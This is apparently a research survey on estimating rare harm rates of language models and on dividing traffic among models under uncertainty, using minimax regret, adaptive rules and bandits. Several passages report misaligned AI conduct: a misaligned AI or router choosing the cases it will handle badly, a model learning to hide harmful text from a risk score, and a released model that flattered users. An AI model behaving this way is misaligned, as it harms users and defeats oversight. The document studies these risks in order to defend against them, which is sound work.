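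In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much harmful behavior a test with few samples can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when sampled 10,000 times per request. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after 1,000 samples per request.

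To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues created an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This method, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from direct sampling, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Rewording a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for a whole topic.

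Importance sampling can greatly underestimate the failure rate if the unsafe version seldom produces the original model's failures. ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, tries to avoid this for models that developers have trained to fail less often. It reverses that training step by step until failures become common, measures the failure rate there, and extends the trend back to the trained model. On 41 coding tests with versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers and a larger number of unlabelled ones, whereas direct counting could require hundreds of thousands of labelled answers.

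In one test where reversing the training rarely reproduced the original failures, importance sampling gave about a seventy-fifth of the true rate, while ALE was about 30 percent too high. On the longer coding tasks, ALE's largest errors were eight times too low and five times too high. ALE also requires the model's token probabilities from before and after the safety training, which a company that rents a model from a supplier usually can't get. Even if the error were at most a factor of three, an estimate of 4 per 10,000 would become a range from 1.3 to 12, almost the same as B's.

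Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. While the model writes many answers at once, their method copies unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. The estimates are correct on average but can vary a lot. In one story-writing test, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.24 in 100,000. One of the best versions averaged 1.29 over 40 runs, with a spread of 2.0. When the method had no useful information for choosing which answers to copy, 91 percent of runs returned zero, so most estimates can be too low even when their average is correct.

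Liu and colleagues also tested what happens if the definition of harm broadens after sampling. They lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from the reused samples were 11 and 12 for two methods designed to look for the original kind of harm, and between 28 and 33 for four versions of the new method. A developer that expects its definition of harm to change should therefore be careful about reusing samples from a targeted search.

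For even rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on small models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular word or word fragment, with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs with this effect often found none and returned zero. An older method based on the model's internal activity tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's new method was less biased and usually did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but the older method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

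That preference for overestimates suits a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. But when a developer is dividing traffic among models, overestimating one model's harm can send users to a more harmful one.

### Forecasting the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst request in deployment will be. They estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each request in a test set, even if no harmful answer has appeared yet, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

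They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, not of any useful instructions.

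The forecasts can be much less accurate on other kinds of requests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

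One reason is that the highest scores may rise faster than a straight line. Another is that the tests may not include a dangerous kind of request. If one request in 100 million triggers a failure, a million tests will probably include none, but ten billion requests in deployment will include about a hundred. A line drawn through scores for ordinary requests can't be relied on to reveal these failures.

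Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic messages, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three with very little change to the model. But training against a risk score can make the score less reliable, for example if the model learns to put the harmful text later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measures not used in training.

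A forecast for the worst request is most useful when a single failure could cause most of the damage. For harms that add up across users, the developer also needs to know how often dangerous requests occur, because a model whose worst answer is more harmful can still have a lower harm rate.

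## Should the split be random, or depend on the request or the user?

So far, the developer has assigned requests at random because it could not tell them apart in advance. In practice, a router can often identify a request's topic before choosing a model. The developer can then set each model's share of traffic separately for each type of request, and may not need to randomise.

### Separate shares for coding and medicine

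Suppose half the traffic in the running example is coding requests and half is medical questions. Model A causes between 2 and 6 harms per 10,000 conversations of either type. Model B causes between 1 and 3 in coding and between 1 and 21 in medicine, which average to its original interval of 1 to 12. Any coding rates within these bounds can occur with any medical rates within theirs.

In coding, A could be safer by up to 1 harm per 10,000 conversations, and B by up to 5. Each model's share is proportional to its largest possible advantage, so A gets 1/6 of the coding requests. In medicine, A could be safer by up to 19 and B by up to 5, so A gets 19/24 of the medical questions. The largest regret per 10,000 conversations is 0.83 in coding, 3.96 in medicine, and 2.40 overall.

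The next table compares this with other allocations. It measures regret against the best model for each type.

| Allocation | Coding sent to A | Medicine sent to A | Largest regret | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds to A for both types | 67% | 67% | 4.83 | 8 |
| Best single split for both types | 79% | 79% | 3.96 | 7.25 |
| One model for each type | 0 | 100% | 3 | 4.5 |
| Separate split for each type | 17% | 79% | 2.40 | 6.3 |

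The two-thirds split does worst when the harm rates in coding are 6 for A and 1 for B, and those in medicine are 2 for A and 21 for B. Its largest regret is higher than the earlier 3.33 because the comparison is now with sending coding to B and medicine to A, rather than sending all traffic to one model.

Sending all coding requests to B and all medical requests to A, with no randomness, gives a lower largest possible regret and a lower largest possible harm than any split that ignores the type of request. Randomising within each type lowers the largest possible regret further, from 3 to 2.40, but raises the largest possible harm from 4.5 to 6.3.

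If A's harm rate is unknown but the same in coding and medicine, it can no longer be 6 in one and 2 in the other. The best allocation then sends all coding to B and 5/6 of medicine to A, with a largest regret of 2.08. Using A for either type of request causes the most regret when A's rate is 6. The developer can limit that regret with the least possible added harm by taking A off coding, where B can be worse than A by at most 1.

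The bounds for each type have to cover all the requests the router labels as that type, including any it mislabels. If the router labels one in ten medical questions as coding, B's upper bound for requests labeled coding rises from 3 to 4.6, and A's share of those requests rises from 17 to 35 percent.

### Finer types leave less evidence for each

Manski (2004) points out in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* that a planner who knew how every kind of person responds to treatment would choose separately for each combination of observed characteristics. A developer with a limited number of tests can't make that many distinctions. If a model passes 12,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 2.5 per 10,000. If those tests are divided equally among 12 types, the limit for each type is 30 per 10,000. With 1,200 types and ten tests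 for each, it is about 2,600 per 10,000. The developer also needs a lower bound on its detector's sensitivity for every type, which would require labelled examples of each.

Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, showed that if the planner assumes nothing about how results for one type relate to results for another, minimax regret requires it to judge each type only by that type's own data. As the number of types grows, the planner ends up with a rule that uses no data. Tetenov (2017), in the lecture slides *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, extends Stoye's result to a characteristic that varies continuously. A larger sample then doesn't reduce the largest regret at all, because no future case exactly matches a tested one.

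Requests to a chat model are mostly unique, so a developer that treated every wording as a separate type would have the same problem. For a wording that nobody has tested, each model's harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10,000 per 10,000. A developer using minimax regret would send half of these requests to each model, even if A had passed a million tests on similar wordings and B had failed thousands.

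Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls this result "pathological" and avoids it by limiting how much a characteristic can affect outcomes. For example, suppose the developer has tested coding requests only in English, and assumes that each model's harm rate in Portuguese is within a factor of 2 of its rate in English. For Portuguese coding requests, A's interval is then 1 to 12 and B's is 0.5 to 6, so A gets 30 percent of them. Without the assumption, A would get half.

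The developer can also restrict the rules it considers, for instance to those that sort requests into a few broad topics. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, show that with data from an experiment, the gap between the chosen rule and the best rule in a restricted class shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves the guaranteed limit on the gap. But a developer that allows only simple rules may miss a complicated one that would prevent more harm.

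### Choosing one model per type from bounds

Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that enough data would reveal the effect of each treatment. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D’Adamo, 2021) extends their approach to effects that the data can only bound. Unlike Manski's rules, D’Adamo's give everyone of the same type the same treatment. The planner can also restrict which rules are considered, for reasons such as fairness, budget or ease of explanation.

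For minimax regret, D’Adamo scores each type using its bounds. With models in place of treatments, the score is the largest regret from using A for that type minus the largest regret from using B. In the example, the score is 5 − 1 = 4 for coding and 5 − 19 = −14 for medicine. The developer uses B when the score is positive and A when it is negative, so coding goes to B and medicine to A. If the developer had to use one model for both, it would average the scores, weighted by traffic, and get −5, so everything would go to A.

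A type for which either model could be safer by the same amount has a score of zero and doesn't affect the choice. When the bounds don't show which model is safer, using the score is the same as choosing the model with the lower midpoint, as in the earlier comparison of two models without a split. Like the table above, the method assumes that the bounds for different types are independent.

A developer that has to treat all types alike must decide whether to measure regret against the best choice for each type, which it isn't allowed to make, or against the best rule it is allowed to use. D’Adamo mainly uses the first, unrestricted standard because it makes the calculation much easier. The two standards can lead to different shares. A single random split for coding and medicine should send 79 percent of traffic to A under the unrestricted standard, but 67 percent when compared only with using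 one model for everything. The lower figure suits a company whose software can't sort requests. A company that could sort them but prefers not to should use the higher figure, since it could have avoided the extra harm.

D'Adamo applied the method to data from a study of subsidised job training in the United States. Allowing for bounds substantially changed who would be trained, compared with existing methods that assume the effects are known exactly. Two cautious rules based only on worst cases would have assigned training to nobody.

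In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) start from an existing rule and look for the change with the largest guaranteed improvement. If no change is sure to help, they keep the existing rule. They studied an algorithm in Dane County, Wisconsin, that advises judges on releasing people before trial. It flags anyone with at least 4 points on a risk scale as likely to commit a violent crime. People with 3 points never receive the flag, so there is no direct evidence of how the flag would affect their cases. In the same way, a developer that always sends medical questions to model A gets no evidence about how model B would handle them.

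Ben-Michael and colleagues filled the gap by assuming limits on how fast the effect of a flag could change from one score to the next. They used 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the algorithm's advice in about half of them. If a new violent crime is at most seven times as bad as a flag, the data supported raising the threshold to at least 6 points, which would remove 95 percent of the flags. If a crime is given more weight than that, the result depended more on the assumed limits, and the method often kept the old threshold. They could learn little about the other parts of the algorithm.

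If the assumptions hold, this approach limits the chance of making things worse than now, though the planner may miss large improvements. How well it protects users also depends on the starting point. A developer that now sends everything to A would change nothing, because B could be worse in both coding and medicine. A developer that started with B would keep medicine on B, even though B could cause 19 more harms per 10,000 there than A. D'Adamo raises the related objection that the planner has to choose and justify the baseline.

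To judge a change in routing, the developer needs bounds only for the requests that would move to another model. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* to compare decision rules when some outcomes are missing. Suppose all traffic now goes to A and the developer considers moving coding to B. Total harm is between 2 and 6 per 10,000 before the change and between 1.5 and 4.5 after it. Medicine stays on A either way, so its uncertainty cancels out, and the change can prevent at most 2.5 harms and add at most 0.5. Comparing only the two totals would give looser limits of 4.5 harms prevented and 2.5 added.

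### Letting an AI choose the cases

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares their goals but lets it decide which people get a treatment. In one example, a hospital has a procedure that helps some patients and harms the rest. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it helps, loses 1 for each it harms and gets 0 for each it doesn't treat. It knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. It fixes the share of each group that will have the procedure, and the AI uses medical data to choose the patients. An aligned AI chooses those who would benefit, while a misaligned one chooses those who would be harmed.

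Suppose 40 percent of a group would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the hospital's best choice is to treat nobody, which gives a payoff of 0 per patient. If it lets the AI choose 40 percent of the group to treat, the payoff is between −0.4 and 0.4. In a group where 70 percent would benefit, treating everyone gives 0.4 for certain, and letting the AI choose 70 percent gives between 0.1 and 0.7. In both groups, the possible gain from using the AI equals the possible loss.

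On a graph of best-case against worst-case payoffs, the frontier is the set of points where the hospital can't raise one payoff without lowering the other. When the AI's data could in principle reveal exactly who would benefit, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1. If the hospital weighs the two payoffs by Hurwicz's rule, it should then use the AI for every group when it gives the best case more weight, and for no group when it gives the worst case more. The fixed treatment rate limits how much harm a misaligned AI can do. Without it, the AI could treat everyone in the first group who would be harmed, which is 60 percent of the group, for a payoff of −0.6 instead of −0.4.

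The hospital can improve this trade-off by choosing what information the AI receives. Suppose 52 percent of a group would benefit, and the hospital gives the worst case 90 percent of the weight. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, it should choose information that can reveal for certain that a patient won't benefit but never puts anyone's chance of benefiting above about 54 percent. It should then treat 97 percent of the group and let the AI choose which 3 percent to leave out. An aligned AI leaves out patients who would be harmed, which raises the payoff by about 0.033. A misaligned AI leaves out patients with a 54 percent chance of benefiting, which lowers the payoff by about 0.002.

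With the best choice of information, groups in which close to half the patients would benefit offer the best trade-off, so the hospital hands them to the AI first as the hospital gives more weight to the best case. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 52 percent of patients aged 18 to 39 would benefit, and the hospital should use the AI for them as long as the weight on the worst case is below 0.96. The threshold is 0.71 for patients aged 40 to 75, of whom 70 percent would benefit, and 0.56 for those over 75, of whom 10 percent would. These results assume that the hospital can find information with exactly the right limits, and Fudenberg and Liang leave open how it would do so. They also consider only an AI that is either fully aligned or fully misaligned.

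Dividing traffic among models differs from the problem Fudenberg and Liang study. The developer chooses among several models that could all cause harm, whereas the designer in their paper uses one AI or none and has a safe default. The developer's models also answer whatever requests they get, instead of selecting cases as Fudenberg and Liang's AI does. If requests are assigned at random, each model's average harm rate applies to the requests it receives.

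If the developer uses an AI router to pick requests within fixed shares, the harm also depends on which requests each model gets. Suppose A would cause harm on 6 of every 10,000 requests and B on 12 others. If two-thirds of the traffic goes to A at random, the expected harm is 8 per 10,000. With the same shares, a misaligned router could cause 18 harms by sending each model the requests it handles badly, while an aligned router could avoid them all by sending those requests to the other model. A developer that doesn't trust its router to pick individual requests can still let it sort them into broad types, then assign the requests within each type at random.

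### Equal odds beforehand, unequal harm afterwards

Under a random split, two people who ask the same medical question have the same chance of getting a given model. But one may get model A and the other model B, and if A causes 2 harms per 10,000 and B causes 12, the second person faces six times the risk. Manski considers the objection that this violates the principle of "equal treatment of equals". A random split satisfies the principle before the draw but violates it afterwards, when the two people have been given different models.

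Democratic societies usually expect equal treatment afterwards too. In the United States, for example, people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. Manski notes exceptions, such as random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam War draft lottery. He concedes that governments did not introduce these to cope with uncertainty about which policy works best, but thinks they show some willingness to accept unequal treatment.

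Clinical trials are a closer precedent, since doctors assign patients at random because they don't know which treatment is better. Medical ethics allows this only under "clinical equipoise", when the evidence doesn't show that either treatment is superior. Manski regards equipoise as essentially another word for ambiguity. A and B meet that condition as long as neither dominates. But trial participants are volunteers, whereas Manski's allocation draws on the whole population. The precedent therefore supports random assignment between A and B, but less strongly when users haven't agreed to it.

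Equal treatment also means that everyone may get the less safe model. Manski treats a preference for equal treatment as deontological, meaning that it is a matter of duty, separate from the harm a policy causes. He accepts that society may sometimes insist on equal treatment and give up the advantages of splitting. In the coding and medicine example, using one model for each type of request, so that all medical questions get the same model, raises the largest regret by a small amount, from 2.40 to 3. Using the same model for both types would raise it to 5.

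Manski observes that people often accept different treatment for different groups when there is reason to think the groups respond differently. This makes sorting requests by topic easy to defend. Sorting users by age or nationality is harder, even if harm rates differ, because users can't change these characteristics and may see the sorting as discrimination. A developer can exclude such characteristics from its rules and calculate how much this raises the largest regret.

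Asking for consent would answer part of the objection to a random split. The developer could tell users that it is unsure which model is safer and let them choose A. If 20 percent chose A, the developer would have to send about 42 percent of the remaining traffic to B to keep B's overall share at one-third. But the users who remained might ask riskier questions than those who left, so the developer would need bounds for that group. Users also can't consent on behalf of people who don't use the service, such as the customers of a company that runs insecure code written by B.

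The developer must also decide whether to pick a model at random for each conversation or keep each user on one model. Unlike an x-pox patient, a person who has 100 conversations a year with an AI service can spread their own risk across both models. Suppose again that A causes 2 harms per 10,000 conversations and B causes 12. The table shows the chance that this person suffers at least one harm in a year.

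| How the developer assigns models | Chance of at least one harm in a year |
|---|---|
| User always gets A | 2.0% |
| User always gets B | 11.3% |
| New draw for each conversation, two-thirds to A | 5.2% |

Total expected harm is the same whether the developer picks a model at random once per user or once per conversation, provided users ask similar questions and the models' harm rates don't depend on how long someone has used them. Picking for each conversation spreads the risk much more evenly among users, which is a good reason to prefer it when fairness is the main concern.

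There are also reasons to keep a user on one model. The user can learn its habits and weaknesses, and changing models in the middle of a long project may cause mistakes. If someone becomes ill after weeks of advice from both models, the developer may be unable to tell which one was responsible. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, may develop only after long use of the same model. The developer could compromise by redrawing each user's model at random every month. Over a year, most users would get both models, and the developer could still trace harms that appear within a few days of a conversation.

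## Should the shares change as evidence comes in?

So far, the developer has chosen its shares once and kept them. In practice, it can revise them every month as test results, flags and late complaints arrive. More traffic reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reveal harm the developer can't observe.

### Recomputing the split for each cohort

In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) considers a planner who treats a new group of patients, or cohort, every year. The *adaptive minimax-regret rule* applies the minimax-regret formula to each cohort, using the bounds the planner has at that time. Once the planner knows which treatment is better, everyone gets it.

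In one of Manski's examples, the outcome is how many of the next five years a patient lives. Patients on the old drug live 3.5 of those years on average. The planner knows nothing about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5. A year later, 10 percent of the first patients on the new drug have died, so the average must be between 0.9 and 4.5 years. Each further year narrows the interval.

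| Years since introduction | Average years lived on the new drug | Share given the new drug | Largest regret (years of life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

In the first year, half as many patients die on the new drug as on the old one, but the new drug's share falls slightly. The share is the fraction of the new drug's interval that lies above 3.5, and the first year's deaths rule out both the highest and the lowest values. In another of Manski's examples, a new treatment's share rises from 59 to 74 percent between years 10 and 12, then drops to zero in year 18, when the planner learns that the old treatment is better. A rising share is therefore not a sign that the new option will prove better.

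The rule never gives one cohort a worse allocation to benefit later cohorts, so it may not minimise the largest total regret across all cohorts. Manski leaves open which rule would. The conflict between current and later cohorts is usually small in a large population, because even a small share produces a large test group. Rare harms are an exception, because even a large test group may contain few of them. An untested model compared with one that causes 5 harms per 10,000 conversations gets one conversation in 2,000. On a service with ten million conversations a month, that is 5,000 conversations, in which a model as safe as the old one would cause two or three harms.

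In the running example, B's upper bound is 12 per 10,000 conversations because the detector flags 3 per 10,000 and may catch as few as a quarter of B's harms. Suppose the developer collects more examples of B's harmful conversations and uses them to gradually raise that lower bound of a quarter.

| Lowest sensitivity to B's harms | B's interval | Share of B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 to 12 | 33% | 3.33 |
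| 3/8 | 1 to 8 | 45% | 2.73 |
| 1/2 | 1 to 6 | 56% | 2.22 |
| 3/4 | 1 to 4 | 71% | 1.43 |

Even a floor of 100 percent would leave B's interval at 1 to 3, which still overlaps A's, so B would get 83 percent of the traffic. If the planner never learns which treatment is better, the split lasts indefinitely, and Manski notes that the rule still works in that case.

### Partial approval of new drugs

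Manski proposed the rule as an alternative to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. A new drug goes through three phases of trials. The last usually takes about three years and involves several hundred to several thousand volunteers. Hardly any other patients can get the drug until the FDA decides whether to approve it. After that, doctors can prescribe it without limit if it was approved, or not at all if it wasn't.

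Drug trials are often too short to measure what matters to patients, so researchers rely on surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) argues that identification problems like this one cause most wrong decisions, since the trials are usually large enough to keep sampling error small. Wrongly rejecting a drug is often permanent, because nobody uses the drug and no further data arrive. A developer that retires a model because of its flag rate runs the same risk.

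Under Manski's proposal, the last phase of a drug trial would continue until researchers had measured the outcomes of real interest. Meanwhile, the manufacturer would get a renewable licence to sell a limited quantity of the drug. A board of experts would set the bounds on the drug's effectiveness, and the FDA would use the minimax-regret share to set the limit. When the trial ended, the FDA would make a longer-term decision to approve or prohibit the drug.

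The full rule would assign all patients at random. Manski thought this unrealistic in the United States, so the proposal randomises only the trial's volunteers and lets the manufacturer sell the rest of its quota in the ordinary way. The buyers may differ from other patients, which makes their results less informative.

The blog Healthcare Economist objects that limited release would be hard to defend politically, because if the drug works, other patients should get it too, and if it may be harmful, it shouldn't be sold at all. The minimax-regret answer is that nobody yet knows which is true, and the limit reduces the damage from either mistake. The blog also points out that longer trials would make drug development more expensive, and that even an expert couldn't tell whether the right limit was 1,000 or 1,200 doses. The difficulty of choosing an exact limit matters less, since a share slightly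 off the best one raises the largest regret only slightly. In the running example, giving B 30 percent instead of 33 raises the largest regret from 3.33 to 3.5.

### What a staged rollout can detect

Software companies often release a new version in stages. It gets perhaps 1 percent of the traffic, then 10 percent, then everything, provided no alarm goes off. This works well against failures that the developer can see. If a new model causes 50 visible harms per 10,000 conversations, a service with ten million conversations a month would suffer 500 of them in a month at 1 percent of traffic, compared with 50,000 after a full release. (It works less well when a small exposure does most of the damage.)

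But model B would pass every stage and end up with all the traffic, because it gets fewer flags than A. The largest regret would then be 10 instead of 3.33. Later stages also add little information about the flag rate. At 1 percent of traffic, a month gives about 30 flags for B and a standard error of 0.55 per 10,000. At 10 percent, the standard error falls to 0.17, but B's interval still runs from about 1 to 12.

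A stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If users typically notice bad financial advice after two months, a two-day stage can't reveal it, however many users it includes.

A staged rollout starts with a small share to limit the damage while the developer looks for visible failures, whereas the minimax-regret share balances the harms the developer can't rule out. A developer could use both, raising B's share in stages to one-third and holding it there until other evidence narrows the bounds.

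### Routing among newly arriving models

A *bandit algorithm* adjusts the shares continuously. It tries each option, observes the results, and shifts traffic towards the options that have done better. In this literature, regret is the total shortfall over all requests compared with the best choice. If this total grows more slowly than the number of requests, the average shortfall per request approaches zero.

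Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, designed such an algorithm, StageRoute, for a company that keeps getting access to new language models. The company can run only a limited number of models at once, has an average budget per request, and can send each model only a limited share of requests. StageRoute takes these limits as inputs, along with the dates on which the company can change its set of models.

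On each of these dates, StageRoute calculates the highest plausible quality and the lowest plausible cost of every available model, given the results so far. It then picks the set of models that would do best on these optimistic figures. A new model has few results, so its figures are very optimistic and it tends to get a trial. Between the dates, StageRoute solves a small linear programme for each request to set the probability of using each model in the set. It draws a model at random with those probabilities, records the quality score and cost of the answer, and updates its estimates.

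Li and Li prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is at most

√(*MKT*) + *NT*/(*MK*)

where *T* is the number of requests, *K* the number of stages, *M* the number of models that can run at once and *N* the number that arrive over the whole period. The first term is the cost of learning how good the running models are. The second is the cost of overlooking good new models, which falls if the company has more slots or updates more often. With *K* near *T*^(1/3) and *M* near *N*^(2/3), the total grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3). For a million requests and 27 models, this means about 100 stages of 10,000 requests, with nine models running at once. Eight times as many requests would halve the average regret. Li and Li also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate of growth, even if it can change its set of models at every request.

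StageRoute was tested on 36,497 requests with recorded scores and costs for 11 models, with a new model added every 5,000 requests. Its choices stayed close to those of an ideal router given every model's average score and cost, except at the start and just after a new model arrived.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the algorithm observes a score for each answer, and that these scores average out to the model's true quality. A developer that wants to minimise harm can't supply such scores. Suppose the models cost the same and the developer scores an answer 1 if the detector doesn't flag the conversation and 0 if it does. StageRoute would learn that B gets fewer flags and send it as much traffic as the limits allow. The average regret would approach zero when measured in flags, as the proof shows. But if B got all the traffic, the average regret in actual harm could stay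 at 10 per 10,000 conversations, which is a million avoidable harms over a billion conversations.

Feeding the algorithm the bounds instead of the flags doesn't solve the problem. An optimistic algorithm would compare A's lowest possible rate, 2, with B's, 1, and choose B every time. Optimism works in ordinary bandit problems because a bad model soon produces bad results, which lower its estimated performance. But B's lower bound never moves, because nobody sees the conversations that would raise it.

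### Paying for information

In *partial monitoring* problems, the learner may not see its losses. Each round, it picks an action and gets a signal that may or may not contain information about the loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification of all such problems with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals. The classes differ in how fast the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows over *n* rounds. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the difference between the easy and hard classes by how much extra loss the learner must accept to get information.

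| Class | Growth of regret | What the learner faces |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | It has nothing to learn |
| Easy | About √*n* | Useful information costs little |
| Hard | *n*^(2/3) | Useful information is expensive |
| Hopeless | In proportion to *n* | No action provides the information it needs |

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with a spam filter that labels each email as spam or not, with a loss of 1 for each wrong label. The filter gets no feedback on its labels, so the problem is hopeless. Suppose it can also answer "don't know", which adds a loss of *c* and reveals whether the email was spam. The problem is then easy if *c* is at most 1/2, the average loss from a random guess, and hard but not hopeless if *c* is higher.

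A developer that only routes requests and counts flags is like the filter that can't answer "don't know". Paying an expert to investigate a conversation is like giving that answer. If each investigation adds a fixed amount to regret, the developer can keep regret proportional to *n*^(2/3) while the number of investigations grows at the same rate. With eight times the traffic, the developer could investigate four times as many conversations, which would be a smaller fraction of the total.

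The theory also assumes that the learner knows in advance how signals relate to losses, which for the developer would mean knowing the detector's sensitivity and specificity. If the developer knew both exactly, it could convert flag rates into harm rates and use an ordinary bandit algorithm on those. It can't do this with only a lower bound on sensitivity. But Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the learner doesn't need to estimate each loss separately, because estimating the differences in loss between actions is enough, as it was for the minimax-regret split.

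### Which audit is worth most

Reviewers' time is limited, so the developer has to decide what to investigate first. A could be safer than B by up to *M*(A) = 10 harms per 10,000, and B safer than A by up to *M*(B) = 5. With the minimax-regret split, the largest regret is

*M*(A)*M*(B)/(*M*(A) + *M*(B)) = 50/15 ≈ 3.33

The table shows what happens if an audit moves one end of one interval by 2.

| Result of the audit | Largest regret | New share of A |
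|---|---|---|
| A's upper bound falls from 6 to 4 | 2.31 | 77% |
| A's lower bound rises from 2 to 4 | 3.08 | 62% |
| B's upper bound falls from 12 to 10 | 3.08 | 62% |
| B's lower bound rises from 1 to 3 | 2.31 | 77% |

Lowering A's upper bound by 2 reduces the largest regret four times as much as lowering B's by 2, even though B has the wider interval. A gets most of the traffic, so the developer gains more from limiting how much worse A could be than B.

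However, the developer can't choose which end of the interval moves. An audit of A might find more harm than expected and raise the lower bound instead. An audit that narrows the interval by 2 leaves the largest regret between 2.31 and 3.08, whichever model it examines, so the developer should also consider how much an audit could narrow each interval. If the developer learned A's harm rate exactly, the largest regret could still be as high as 2.73. If it learned B's exactly, the largest regret would be at most 1, because B's interval is wider.

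It also matters how hard each bound is to tighten. Calibrating the detector could lower A's upper bound from 6 to 4 only if it showed that the detector catches all of A's harms, which is hardly possible. Raising the floor on sensitivity from 67 to 80 percent would lower the bound to 5 and the largest regret to 2.86. Raising the floor for B from 25 to 35 percent would reduce the largest regret by the same amount and may well be easier. On a service with ten million conversations a month, either improvement would lower the limit on avoidable harms by about 480 a month. The expected reduction could be much smaller, and calculating it would require a prior.

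Reading the flagged conversations may take even less effort. If reviewers established that exactly two of A's four flags per 10,000 were real, the largest regret would fall to 1.67. If all four were real, it would fall only to 3.08. An audit can also widen an interval, for instance by revealing a kind of harm nobody had looked for. Manski allows for this, since the rule uses whatever bounds are credible at the time.

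### Limiting harm while learning

A developer may want to try B without letting total harm rise much above its present level. Bandit researchers call this *conservative exploration*. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any time. Their algorithm keeps a budget. Each visitor who sees the old website adds to it, because the old website earns more than the required 90 percent. The algorithm shows a new version only if the budget would stay positive under a cautious estimate of that version's revenue, and otherwise shows the old website.

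For rare harms, the limit has to apply to the number of harms rather than the number of harmless conversations. Suppose an old model is known to cause 5 harms per 10,000 conversations. A rule that protected 90 percent of its harmless conversations would allow about 1,000 harms per 10,000. A limit of 10 percent more harm than the old model causes would allow 5.5. If B could cause 12, moving all traffic to B could add 7 harms per 10,000. The limit allows only 0.5 more, so B can have at most 0.5/7, or about 7 percent, of the traffic. Minimax regret without this limit would give B 36 percent.

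In the setting that Wu and colleagues study, a good new option can soon be used more freely, because its results raise the cautious estimate. But even if B avoids flags, its cautious estimate stays at 12 and its share at 7 percent until an audit lowers the upper bound. With an upper bound of 8, B could have 17 percent. A later framework, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), applies the limit to the rewards actually received. A developer that sees only some of the harm couldn't check such a limit.

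### How developers phase in and withdraw models

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the clearest public example of a misleading test. Before launching an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Those users liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

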